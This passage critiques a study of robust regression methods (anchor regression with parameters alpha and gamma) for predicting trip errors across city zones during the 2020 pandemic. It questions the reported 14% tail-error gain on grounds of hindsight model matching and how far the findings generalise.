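For all three kinds of model, lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones, weighted by trips, at a similar mean error. The improvement extended to roughly the worst fifth of zones. The paper presents these results as plots, but an earlier version of the study gives a number for the linear model. In that version, which used 300,000 training trips and 242 zones, the error in the worst tenth was about 14% lower with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$ than with anchor regression at $\gamma=16$.

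This is a useful gain on real data, but the comparison matches models by their mean errors in April 2020, which nobody could have known when choosing $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ in July 2019. If the zones are about equally noisy, the method at $\gamma=1$ is also close to a tail average of the whole error, so separating shift from noise may not explain the 14% gain. The pandemic is also a single event that changed the whole city over time, whereas the robustness set describes differences between zones in one month. The result suggests that these two kinds of change overlapped, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the same in another city or crisis.
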